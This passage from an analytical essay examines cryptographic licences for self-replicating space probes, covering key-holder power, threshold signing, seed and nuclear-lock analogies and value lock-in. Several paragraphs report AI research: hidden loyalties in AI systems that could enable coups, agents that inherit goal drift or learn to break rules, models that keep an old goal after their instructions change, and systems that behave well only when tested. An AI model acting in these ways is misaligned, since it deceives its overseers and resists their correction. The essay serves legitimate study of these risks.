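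Precedent is less encouraging for a single worldwide key-holder. States resist new bodies with authority over them, and Haqq-Misra points to those that stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention because it created such a body to govern the seabed. He offers this as a working hypothesis that future politics might overturn. The physical limits are firmer. Communication delays may force some local autonomy on any interstellar mission, and projects that outlast their founders need unprecedented ways to hand over management. In the worked case, the request rule needs an office that keeps answering requests for 109,000 years to cover just the first 1,000 light-years.

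### Whether a licence escapes the objection

The objection is strongest against punishment. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that if an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather leave the job to somebody else. Government that relies on punishing wrongdoing at such distances is "doomed to failure". A licence avoids this problem because the probe needs permission before it acts, so the origin does not have to detect a violation, send a fleet or persuade anyone to obey.

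Distance therefore limits the origin's power to permit replication far more than its power to refuse it. A probe too far away to receive any signal never gets a licence and so cannot replicate, provided that it carries no pre-issued licences and its verifier works. Olson observes that expansion would continue indefinitely if the settlers of each galaxy found their own reasons to settle the next, however much their values drifted. Under a licence rule, they would also need a licence from the origin.

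But the verifier has to do a garrison's job at the distant star, so the licence removes the need for an army only as long as the verifier can withstand, without help, the people or machines around it that want to make copies. After a few thousand years of separate history, a settlement may no longer see why it should obey the origin, and it will have the verifier and plenty of time to study it. Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent monitor on every probe. The monitor would keep a decisive advantage over the whole colony, watch its industry and its new AI systems, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the monitor. A simple device that checks signatures may be enough for an unattended factory, but to stop a settlement of engineers from building a replicator without a verifier, the origin would need something close to Forethought's monitor.

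The Arb Research post suggests that a government unable to rule colonies might send machines to gather resources and bring them home without founding settlements. The machines would be especially attractive if they could replicate and travel on to further stars, but the same difficulty arises, because the government would have to trust them not to found settlements of their own. A licence could limit their copying, though it could not guarantee that the machines would bring the resources home.

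Governing how a settlement behaves is harder still. The forum post *far coordination* argues that an interstellar civilization could not enforce a ban on simulating sentient beings to torture them without some way to coordinate across vast distances. A signer could threaten to withhold licences from a settlement that broke the ban, but the threat weakens with distance. The penalty would reach a settlement 5 light-years away about ten years after the offence, and one 1,000 light-years away after about 2,000 years, when the offenders might be long dead. The threat would not deter a settlement that did not want to expand.

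The signer would also have to learn of the offence, and the offenders might control the transmitter. Stopping all copying requires no information about any settlement, but to refuse one settlement while licensing its neighbours, the signer needs reliable reports from all of them. At long range, these reports are old, second-hand or missing.

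## Does the licence put the cosmic future in the hands of the key-holders?

The key-holders can stop all copying simply by ceasing to sign. This suggests an argument that a licence rule would hand them most of the long-run future:

1. Almost all usable resources lie beyond the home system.
2. Using those resources requires new copies of the probes.
3. Every copy requires a valid signature.
4. Whoever controls the signing key can refuse a signature or set terms for it.
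5. Therefore, whoever controls the signing key controls most of the future.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about signed licences, although parts of it appear in writing on space settlement and concentrated power.

### Testing the premises

Most resources almost certainly lie outside the home system. Even if only one in a million of the Galaxy's 400 billion stars had anything worth using, the home system would hold about one part in 400,000 of the Galaxy's useful resources. The conclusion also assumes that the value of the future grows roughly in step with the resources people use. Someone who cares mainly about good lives at home, or who thinks the thousandth settled star adds far less than the first, may feel that a refusal to expand loses little.

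Using those resources may not require probes that copy themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that small spacecraft could fly at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies outside it, and that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably supply enough energy. A civilization able to do this could send one probe from home to each star, so no probe would have to copy itself and fly on. Power would then lie with whoever controlled the launchers. However, MacAskill's spacecraft would carry robots that build an industrial base on arrival, so a licence rule that covered all self-replicating machinery would still apply to them. A civilization that could launch only a few probes would also still need them to copy themselves.

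A settlement can also use its own star's resources without sending out another probe. The key-holders therefore cannot take back stars that people or machines have already settled, and refusing a licence matters less the later they do it. When probes have reached 1,000 stars, the key-holders still control expansion to practically all the rest of the Galaxy. Once settlements occupy half its stars, a refusal affects only the other half and whatever lies beyond the Galaxy.

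Every copy requires a signature only as long as no settlement defeats its verifier, and that becomes less likely as the expansion grows. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a single lasting failure of control can cancel all the successes, because the descendants who escape can expand without limit. He expects this problem to grow with the number of colonies, the distances between them and the level of technology. For example, if each settlement independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of ever defeating its verifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with 100 settlements and 95 per cent with 3,000. Once one succeeds, the key-holders would still control the licensed probes but would no longer control the cosmic future.

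The fourth premise is true of whoever actually controls the key, who may not be the official key-holders. A government could force them to sign or to stop signing. A law could require them to license any probe that met published standards, much as a land registrar has to record any valid sale. But the law would bind them only while somebody at home could enforce it. If they issued all the licences before launch, they would have no power left afterwards.

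The argument also assumes that one key governs every probe. If five states launched probes with five different keys, a state that refused to let its own probes replicate could not stop the other four states' probes from spreading.

Early in an expansion from a single origin, if there is one key and the verifiers work, the key-holders decide whether anyone from their civilization will use most of the resources within reach, and on what terms. That power is enormous, but it does not by itself let them govern the settlements.

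### How a veto becomes command

A plain licence limits only the number and place of copies, so the key-holders can veto new settlements but cannot tell existing ones how to live. A settlement that has a star's worth of energy and no wish to expand can ignore them indefinitely.

Conditions on new copies change this without force. Suppose that 1,000 settlements already exist when the key-holders begin to require every new copy to carry a particular constitution and the machines to enforce it. The existing settlements can carry on as before, so the key-holders don't have to overrule anybody. But if the number of settlements doubles each generation, there will be 1,024,000 after ten generations, and 99.9 per cent will have begun under the required constitution.

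The key-holders could also refuse to license an existing settlement until it adopted a certain law. Like any threat to withhold licences, this would work only on settlements that wanted to grow.

A licence would give the key-holders full command if it required each copy to contain equipment that needs further signatures to keep running. If a settlement's power plant shut down unless a new signature arrived every century, the settlement would depend on the key-holders for its survival. The key-holders could then use a rule that began as a limit on copying to shut down a society. The mathematics of signatures is the same for both uses, so the verifier has to be designed to limit the signer's power.

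A licence that names a star also decides who gets it. MacAskill considers what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer. The first owners could then keep them indefinitely, apart from sales and gifts, so the initial division of the stars would strongly influence who held them in the end. Under finders keepers, the groups with the most power at the start of settlement would keep it. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a procedure based on principle could rest on the wrong principle. Key-holders who issued licences star by star would be making this division, even if they didn't see it that way. But easy defence would also work against them, because settlements could hold off the origin as well as invaders.

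### Who chooses the public key?

The key-holders have power only because the probes accept their signature. The probes' designers gave them that power by choosing the public key installed in the first probes. The designers also choose which terms the verifier can read, how many key-holders have to sign, and whether anyone can ever replace the key. The key-holders may be unable to change these decisions.

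An engineer could therefore take control of the programme without stealing the signing key, by putting a different public key into the probes before launch. The probes would then carry somebody else's key, even if nine respected people had generated the official one at a ceremony and sworn to guard it.

Inspectors could catch a simple swap by choosing a finished probe at random, asking the nine to sign a test licence and checking that the verifier accepted it. But the test would not reveal a verifier that accepted a hidden key as well as the official one. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to examine the whole verifier, including its hardware, and the machines that built it. They would have to do this before launch, because every copy would inherit the hidden key and nobody could recall the probes.

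### Sharing the key

The obvious remedy for one person's power over the key is to divide it. In threshold signing, each of n key-holders has a share of the signing key, and any m of them can produce a valid signature together. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 shows how such shares can work. For a threshold of two, suppose the secret is the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each key-holder knows a different point elsewhere on the line. A single key-holder learns nothing about the secret, because a line through one point could cross the axis at any height, but any two can combine their points to draw the line and find it. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. In threshold signing, however, nobody has to assemble the whole key, because each participant uses their share to compute part of the signature.

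If any m of the n key-holders can sign a licence, then any n − m + 1 can block it, because their refusal leaves only m − 1 willing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine key-holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and that the corrupt ones work together.

| Rule | Needed to sign | Enough to block | Chance that corrupt members can sign alone | Chance that corrupt members can block |
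|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of nine | 2 | 8 | 23% | 1 in 12 million |
| Five of nine | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Eight of nine | 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | 23% |

A founder who feared runaway replication above all would require eight of the nine members to sign, which would let any two stop the expansion. Even if they wanted the expansion, two members could withhold their signatures until the others accepted conditions they favoured, such as a place for their religion in every new settlement. The other seven could refuse, but no probe would make a copy while the two sides argued. A high threshold therefore gives a bargaining advantage to members who are content with no expansion, because they can wait longer than those who want it. Losing a key share has the same effect as refusing to sign.

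More key-holders would reduce both risks if their failures were independent. With 99 members and a simple majority, the chance that a corrupt group could either sign or block would fall far below one in a billion on the same assumptions. But failures in real committees are not independent. Members may share a government, a political movement or a computer supplier, and one event could then corrupt most of them together. Choosing key-holders with different ties therefore matters more than adding key-holders.

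Giving shares to settlements could provide that variety, but distance would make licensing slow. Hanson observes that distant colonists cannot take part in government as equals without greatly slowing everything down. If the fifth signature had to come from 1,000 light-years away, the request and reply for each licence would take at least 2,000 years. A civilization in a hurry would keep all nine key-holders at home, and the settlements would live under terms that none of their own people had agreed to.

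### What would the key-holders want?

Hanson gives a reason to expect them to refuse. Human institutions have grown from bands of foragers to global organizations, and he thinks strong world government is likely in the coming centuries. People would come to rely on it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of values between generations. Independent colonies would threaten this, since any of them could allow unlimited population growth or develop industries that outcompeted those at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. The authorities would therefore want to ban colonies or control them tightly, and because control is so hard at such distances, Hanson expects them to be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit.

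Hanson's forecast of a world government is open to doubt, but a civilization that has agreed on a single key for all its probes is already close to having one. It is harder to judge how a licence would change the authorities' choice about expansion. A licence makes tight control easier, so a government that would otherwise have banned all expansion might permit some. It also makes a ban easier, because the government would not have to pass a law or pursue offenders. Even if a majority favoured expansion, there might be none if enough key-holders to block it preferred the status quo.

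A commenter on Hanson's post doubts that any ban could last, since people escape every year even from North Korea. Leaving without a licence would be harder than crossing a border, because the group would have to build a replicator with no verifier. Even so, a permanent ban would be hard to maintain, since one successful escape in a million years might defeat it.

Ming China sent large fleets as far as East Africa, then ended the voyages in the 1430s for its own reasons. Other states could still sail the oceans because they had ships and did not need China's permission. A sole key-holder who gave up expansion would be making that choice for everyone.

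MacAskill worries more about what powerful people would do with the world they controlled than about whether they would forbid growth. He accepts that even a global dictator might give up power or think carefully about what to value, but he expects a bad result for three reasons. First, people who win struggles for power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, which raises the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. Second, moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views, and a dictator never has to listen to opponents. Third, dictatorship removes the chance for groups with different moral views to trade, because a single ruler has no need to bargain. For example, if one group cared mostly about nature at home and another about the number of happy lives around other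 stars, a bargain could give each most of what it wanted.

These reasons apply unequally to key-holders. The warning about character is strongest for people who seize the key or compete for it, and weaker for officials chosen by lot. Members of a committee would at least argue with one another. The loss of outside pressure is harder to avoid. MacAskill notes that even a non-dictatorial world government would lack competitors, which have historically been an important source of pressure to change. Similarly, a badly treated settlement would have no rival signing office to turn to.

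A small group might also take the key from whoever first held it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups required. They warn about AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into systems that others trust, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. A signing office that relied on AI to assess requests would be exposed to all three risks. If one company supplied the systems for all nine key-holders, a single hidden loyalty could produce enough signatures to meet any threshold. The probes would not react, because the signatures would still be valid.

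### Seeds that growers cannot replant

Two existing technologies let a designer control what others can do with a product after it leaves the factory, and both show how people respond to such control. In March 1998, the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a method for making a crop's seeds sterile. The seller treats the seed with a chemical before sale. The treated seed grows into a normal crop, but a gene that activates late in the next generation's development kills the embryos, so growers cannot replant the harvest and have to buy new seed. Critics called this method terminator technology. It is one of a family called genetic use restriction technologies.

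Governments responded within about two years. In 2000, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that states not approve such products for field testing until adequate scientific data justified it. They also recommended against commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had examined the effects on nature, food security, health and society (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*). This was not a binding ban. The campaign group ETC Group (2000) complained that a minority of delegates from northern countries had not heeded the calls of many other nations, and that the text left each state to decide on a complete moratorium. A report in the conservation journal Oryx, *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), nevertheless described the decision as a call for a moratorium, and the word is still used.

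The moratorium came under pressure at a meeting in Granada in January 2006. Delegates reaffirmed it but, at Australia's insistence, added language about further research with case-by-case risk assessment, according to Third World Network's *Update on the Granada Meeting*. Two months later, the convention's eighth conference upheld the moratorium, as World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity* reports. In June 2026, the convention's website still carried the recommendation and showed no decision to lift it. No company appears to have sold sterile seed of this kind to growers.

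The Convention on Biological Diversity distinguishes two versions of the technology, which correspond closely to veto and command. The variety-specific version makes the next generation sterile. In the trait-specific version, the seller lets farmers replant the harvest but keeps control over what the copies can do, because a useful trait, such as pest resistance, may stay switched off until the farmer buys a chemical that activates it.

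The comparison with sterile seed fails in several ways. Growers already existed when the patent appeared, they had other seed to plant, and many had governments that represented them at the negotiations. The settlements that would live under a licence do not exist when designers choose the verifier, so they cannot object in time. Sterile seed also works like a counter set to a single generation, with no signer who can approve another one later. Its most obvious benefit was the seller's income, although the convention's parties also wanted studies of whether it could limit the spread of engineered genes, so a public that rejected sterile seed might still accept a licence that protected it from runaway replication.

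Companies could also get much of the same control through the courts. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a farmer may not reproduce patented seed by planting and harvesting it without the patent holder's permission. A court can enforce such a ruling against a farm in Indiana but could not enforce one against a factory orbiting another star, so the origin would have more reason than a seed company to build the restriction into the product.

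### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a secret code. It is closer to a licence than sterile seed is, because a distant authority holds the code that the people beside the weapon need. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

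An attached memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- to guard against a single deranged individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
- to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

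Wiesner thought existing measures had already achieved the first aim at least in part. He did not think anyone could fully achieve the last without weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to bypass the lock. A licence designer faces a similar range of problems. Stopping one rogue engineer is much easier than stopping a whole settlement that has the probe.

Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. If circumstances required it, the American custodian beside the weapon could have them, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks. The same device could therefore concentrate control in a distant headquarters or leave it almost where it had been. A licence rule allows the same choice, since the origin or every settlement could hold a signing key, but the origin can refuse a licence only if the settlements don't hold the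 key themselves.

The armed forces resisted the locks for years, partly because they feared that a weapon might fail in a war. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nobody would lack them. The Air Force has disputed this. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story concerns launch controls, which are separate from the lock inside a warhead. If Blair was right, the Air Force turned a safeguard into a formality because it feared a blocked launch more than an unauthorised one. Key-holders could do the same by signing a licence that let every probe copy itself anywhere, for ever.

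The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested whether remote codes could control weapons in someone else's physical possession. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, while Moscow kept operational control. Budjeryn and Bunn write in the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (2020) that in mid-1993 many missile units in Ukraine, including some with custody of warheads, took Ukrainian military oaths. They judge that Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop what it lacked in a relatively short time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts as saying that Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and taken complete control within 12 to 18 months. That figure is second-hand, but both accounts suggest that Moscow's codes would only have delayed Ukraine from taking control.

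Ukraine gave up the warheads for political reasons before it took control of them. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom pledged to respect Ukraine's borders, and by 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. Ukraine also received reactor fuel as compensation and help dismantling its missiles. If it had kept the weapons, it would have faced isolation and lost economic aid it badly needed. Russia broke its pledge in 2014, which would give any later holder of locked machinery a reason to distrust a similar bargain.

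A settlement would be in a stronger position than Ukraine was. The locks on nuclear weapons restrict the use of finished devices, but a settlement would have a factory that might be able to build a whole new probe without the verifier. It would also have no neighbours able to cut off its trade. Most importantly, the codes in Ukraine had to hold only while diplomats a few hours' flight away negotiated. If a settlement 50 light-years from home needed 18 months to defeat its verifier, it would finish more than 48 years before the origin learned it had begun.

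## How could a licence fix early values for good?

If settlements cannot defeat their verifiers, the people who design the first probes may shape every later settlement. They can fix the values written into the probe's design, such as the constitution each new settlement starts with. They can also fix who signs the licences and, most importantly, the procedure for changing the values or the signer.

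### Why the procedure for change matters most

A signer who can approve new designs can correct a bad constitution in later copies. Even a signer whom nobody can replace may decide to do so. A procedure that permits no change rules out this correction, whatever people at the origin come to believe.

Suppose every verifier accepts a single public key, and three thousand years after launch the key-holders decide that delegates from the settlements should issue licences instead. Whether they can hand over power depends on where the founders put the rule that every copy must contain the origin's public key. If the rule is only a term in each licence, the key-holders can license copies that carry the delegates' key. Older probes will still accept only the old key, but the new generation will accept the delegates' key. If the founders built the rule into the verifier, the verifier will reject any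 such copy, even if everyone at the origin wants the reform.

The key-holders could give the delegates the signing key itself, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. They would also be helpless if someone stole the key or found a way to compute it from the public key. Distant probes would accept the forger's licences for as long as the probes kept replicating.

Founders who don't want to rule anyone might still make the key permanent, which could fix the signer for millions of years. If a verifier accepts any replacement signed by the current key, a thief who holds that key for one day can name a new one and shut out the rightful owners. A permanent key also makes a promise more believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that advanced AI could let countries make commitments they cannot revoke, such as to retaliate if attacked.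 A verifier that no later government could alter would be a similar commitment, and rivals who feared runaway replication might insist on it.

### How the frontier filters itself

If a settlement's verifier allows only designs signed by the origin to be copied, a settlement that rewrites its founding design may flourish at its own star but cannot found others. All new settlements therefore come from those that kept the signed design, and the same check applies to each generation.

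For illustration, suppose that each new settlement has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the founding values, and that no lineage ever returns to them. Without a filter, the share of lineages that still hold those values after 500 generations is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%.

Barlow's probes would need about twice that many generations to cross the Galaxy. With a perfect filter, only settlements that still hold the original values make copies, so 99 per cent of each new generation holds them too. The share is the same after 5,000 generations as after 500.

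The filter prevents settlements that depart from the early values from having descendants, so faithful settlements can take the stars those descendants would have settled. It doesn't make any settlement more faithful, since 1 per cent of each generation still departs.

The calculation applies equally to good and bad values. Either a founding ban on slavery or a founding rule that permits it would survive in 99 per cent of new settlements.

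Real filters would leak, and the effect would depend on the kind of leak. The figures below assume that every settlement able to copy itself makes the same number of copies.

| Filter | Share of the 500th generation with the original values |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Perfect | 99% |
| Misses one departed settlement in ten at each check | 98.9% |
| Perfect, except that one departure in 10,000 disables the verifier for good | 97.5% |
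| Perfect, except that one departure in 100 disables the verifier for good | 40% |

If the check misses one departed settlement in ten, it makes little difference, because the missed settlement's descendants have to pass the check again. But if a departure disables the verifier, all of that settlement's descendants escape the check. The filter keeps removing 1 per cent of the licensed lineages each generation, while nothing removes the escaped ones. The escaped lineages would probably do even better than the table suggests, because they would not have to wait for licences.

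The designers also have to decide how much a copy can change before it counts as a departure. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which studies probes that prey on one another, suggests that a probe could recognize a range of similar designs as its own kind, so a small mutation would still be acceptable. If a verifier used such a range and compared each copy with its parent, many small changes could add up to a large one. Comparing each copy with the signed original prevents this, but it also blocks improvements. The paper speculates that natural selection among mutated probes could produce many species of vastly better probes.

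### What the signature does not certify

The worked example treats values as part of the design, but a signature certifies only the design, not how a settlement behaves or what its inhabitants come to believe. They may stop believing in their founding constitution without changing it, and their factory will still pass the check.

Any copy a probe makes will start again from the signed design, so the probe's new beliefs do not enter the copy's blueprint. The probe can still influence the copy in other ways, because a young settlement needs scientific data, news and advice, and its nearest source is likely to be the settlement that launched it.

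An AI agent that keeps to its goal when it starts fresh can drift from it after taking over from a predecessor that had drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximize profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

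Values can also change through a machine's own experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested AI agents that adapt their strategies after release. Some learned that breaking a rule brought rewards, and others copied agents that broke rules. Models that began with the intended values moved quickly towards behaviour that violated them. The experiments used short tasks and models that were not built to keep their values for millennia, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast a probe's values would drift. They do show that checking a design at the start is not enough if the machine keeps learning.

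The key-holders could also refuse licences to settlements whose reports, however late, showed a change in conduct. But a settlement that wanted a licence would have a reason to hide such a change, so this policy would favour good liars as well as faithful settlements. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar problem in testing AI systems, which could behave well in every test and badly only in situations the testers cannot reproduce, such as very long ones. A thousand years of independent life around another star would also be hard to reproduce.

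A probe could instead carry its own AI judge. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines reloading an original AI system to check whether later ones still follow a constitution, as if Americans could bring back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret theirs. A newly reloaded system would have had no time to drift from its original values, but it would first have to learn how the world has changed, and what it learns may affect its judgement.

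Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them argue. For complex values, they think an institution would prefer one central interpreter as far as the speed of light allows, because separate interpreters might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. Settlers spread across thousands of light-years could not consult a central interpreter quickly, so Finnveden and colleagues propose that every group could carry the same rules for resolving disagreements if they met again.

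### Three conditions for lasting lock-in

Stable values would need more than a filter on copying. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that values could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years if people can preserve them, institutions can pursue them faithfully, and those institutions can prevent disruption. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

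Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments for preservation and for preventing disruption solid. They are less certain about faithful pursuit, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Unless aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, and they put the chance that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more. They do not predict that anyone will build such a society.

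The case that early values could be preserved rests on storing many copies of them. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 70 billion chance of flipping by accident each day. If a machine kept five copies of every bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day, it would have about a 99.99 per cent chance of preserving a thousand terabytes without error for a billion years. This assumes that bits flip independently and that somebody replaces worn-out hardware. A licence adds little except a way to detect deliberate changes to the stored values.

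Pursuing those values faithfully is harder. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that an immortal institution need not have stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values greatly. Software does not age as people do, but it "consistently rots". Finnveden and colleagues propose to limit such changes by resetting AI systems often and having less experienced copies supervise the others. A very cautious institution could also halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

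Software often fails because the hardware and other programs around it have changed. A licence that required every star to have the same factories and computers would prevent some of those changes, but it would also cause stagnation and would not keep the inhabitants faithful to the early values.

The argument about disruption assumes that the institution already has military and economic dominance. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, doubts that competition between societies will disappear as easily as other sources of change. He expects that technology could remove ageing, generational turnover and most natural disasters, but societies might still attack one another. He calls lock-in a weak point in his own case that this century could be the most important in history, though he still considers lock-in a serious possibility. He suggests that competition might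 end if one society gained an overwhelming lead, the great powers divided up the Galaxy, or settlements proved easier to defend than to attack.

Competition could also change values without conquest. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory and their way of life spread. In space, settlements that used all their resources to reproduce might similarly crowd out those that cared about anything else. Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent this without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders.

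A licence would help lock in values mainly by preventing disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a dominant institution may have to stop unauthorized space travel, because people who escaped could build a rival civilization. A licence that covered all self-replicating machinery would make escape much harder. It could also remove the reward for reproducing as fast as possible by limiting every settlement to the same number of copies, though only among settlements whose verifiers still worked. It would not protect against aliens, but Hanson expects any power from Earth to meet them in roughly a billion years, and values that lasted until then would easily count as locked in.

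### How short-term control can become permanent

Founders could extend their control in stages, so they do not need a verifier that will last a million years when they launch the first probe. MacAskill describes how rulers could reach what he calls lock-in escape velocity. A world government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on.

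A licence can fix early values for good only if the rulers' risk of losing power falls fast enough. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, they would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of keeping power for 50 periods.

Key-holders could use the same method. They might launch probes with verifiers that would probably resist tampering for a century, use that century to design a verifier that could last a thousand years, and then license only copies that carried the new one. Settlements with the old verifiers would remain weak points, but they would be a shrinking share of the total.

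The content of the rule could also grow. MacAskill notes that the world might begin by committing only to minimal moral norms and end with a much fuller lock-in. A licence that at first limited only the number of copies could later require a few basic rights, and eventually a whole legal code. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that once a society has set up central enforcement, extra stability may take little further effort. Similarly, when every probe already has a verifier, adding another term to the licence takes almost no extra effort, so the future could be fixed gradually, without anyone deciding to fix it at any particular time.

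### Could a signer keep values open instead?

The same licensing system could also protect the ability to change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, a verifier could accept a new constitution or public key only if two-thirds of the settlements had signed the change after a century of debate. The settlements could then correct the founders' mistakes, but a faction that seized the origin could not rewrite the rules alone.

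Temporary rules are another way to leave room for correction. A licence could require a constitution for the first thousand years, then let each settlement decide what comes next. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. In *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill prefers open-minded and morally exploratory values if lock-in is going to happen anyway, but thinks removing the risk entirely would be even better.

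But a vote keeps values open only if the voters can come to disagree with the founders. MacAskill warns that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that a ruler could design a population to endorse the regime. If a licence required every settlement to have such a population, the settlements could vote freely for a million years and always choose the original constitution. The verifier could confirm that the right keys had signed the result, but not that the voters could have chosen differently.

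*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how social norms change in populations that use AI frequently. It warns of value lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt as people's values change. A licence that required every settlement to carry the same approved AI adviser could cause this lock-in and narrow the range of opinion, even if the people who wrote the licence wanted an open debate.

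Even a legitimately approved and validly signed reform might not change how a settlement's existing machines behave. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the agents' instructions partway through, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

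Openness also lasts only if no generation uses its power to end it. Karnofsky observes that societies opposed to lock-in have ever more chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a society that favours it could lock values in indefinitely. If the chance of somebody closing the procedure for good were 1 per cent each century, the chance that it was still open after 50,000 years would be about 0.7 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the unfiltered lineages, except that the founding value being lost here is openness.

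One defence against lock-in is to make the procedure for change permanent. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. A permanent rule in the verifier would give such a power less discretion, but the founders would have to get the rule right before launch. For example, if the rule required the consent of two-thirds of all settlements and half of them later fell silent, the rest could never approve another change.

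## Would expansion without licences lock in even more?

Giving up the licence would also close off options, because a civilization that lets its probes copy themselves freely can never call them back. That loss may last as long as anything the key-holders could impose.

### After the probes scatter

*AGI and Lock-in* counts such a scattering as a lock-in event because it can make coordination among the groups permanently impossible. One reason is that pursuit is slow. Suppose a probe leaves home at half the speed of light, and its makers regret the launch a century later. A radio message would reach the probe after another 100 years, but whoever or whatever controlled it could ignore the message. A police craft flying at 60 per cent of light speed would catch up after 500 years, 300 light-years from home. A craft flying at the probe's own speed would never catch it, as Wiley's argument about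 predators implies.

Hanson argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the chance to prevent settlers from scattering depends on growth at home. While the home economy is growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who left against its wishes. Once growth and innovation slow down, later expeditions lose that advantage, and settlers at the frontier can largely ignore everyone far behind them.

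Expansion without licences locks in less than a licence could, since it doesn't choose anybody's constitution. It isn't value lock-in as long as powerful settlements hold many different values. But it rules out any future that needs everyone's cooperation, such as one in which a particular weapon is permanently banned. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many groups might agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once. A scattered civilization could no longer guarantee that they never happen.

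### Why the first owners might keep their stars

Scattering may also settle who owns what, if MacAskill is right that the first owners could keep stars that were much easier to defend than to conquer. He calls this condition defence-dominance in his Forethought essay. So far it has always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that between stars, defenders might keep the advantage until there was nothing important left to invent. After that, no new weapon could take the advantage away, and conquest would stop redistributing power.

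The argument assumes, first, that an invader would lose more than it gained. Hanson expects this because interstellar travel takes so many resources that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer than an attacker would need. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader worse off than before. He notes that this threat would not deter invaders who want something other than resources, such as crusaders trying to free slaves or wipe out a heresy.

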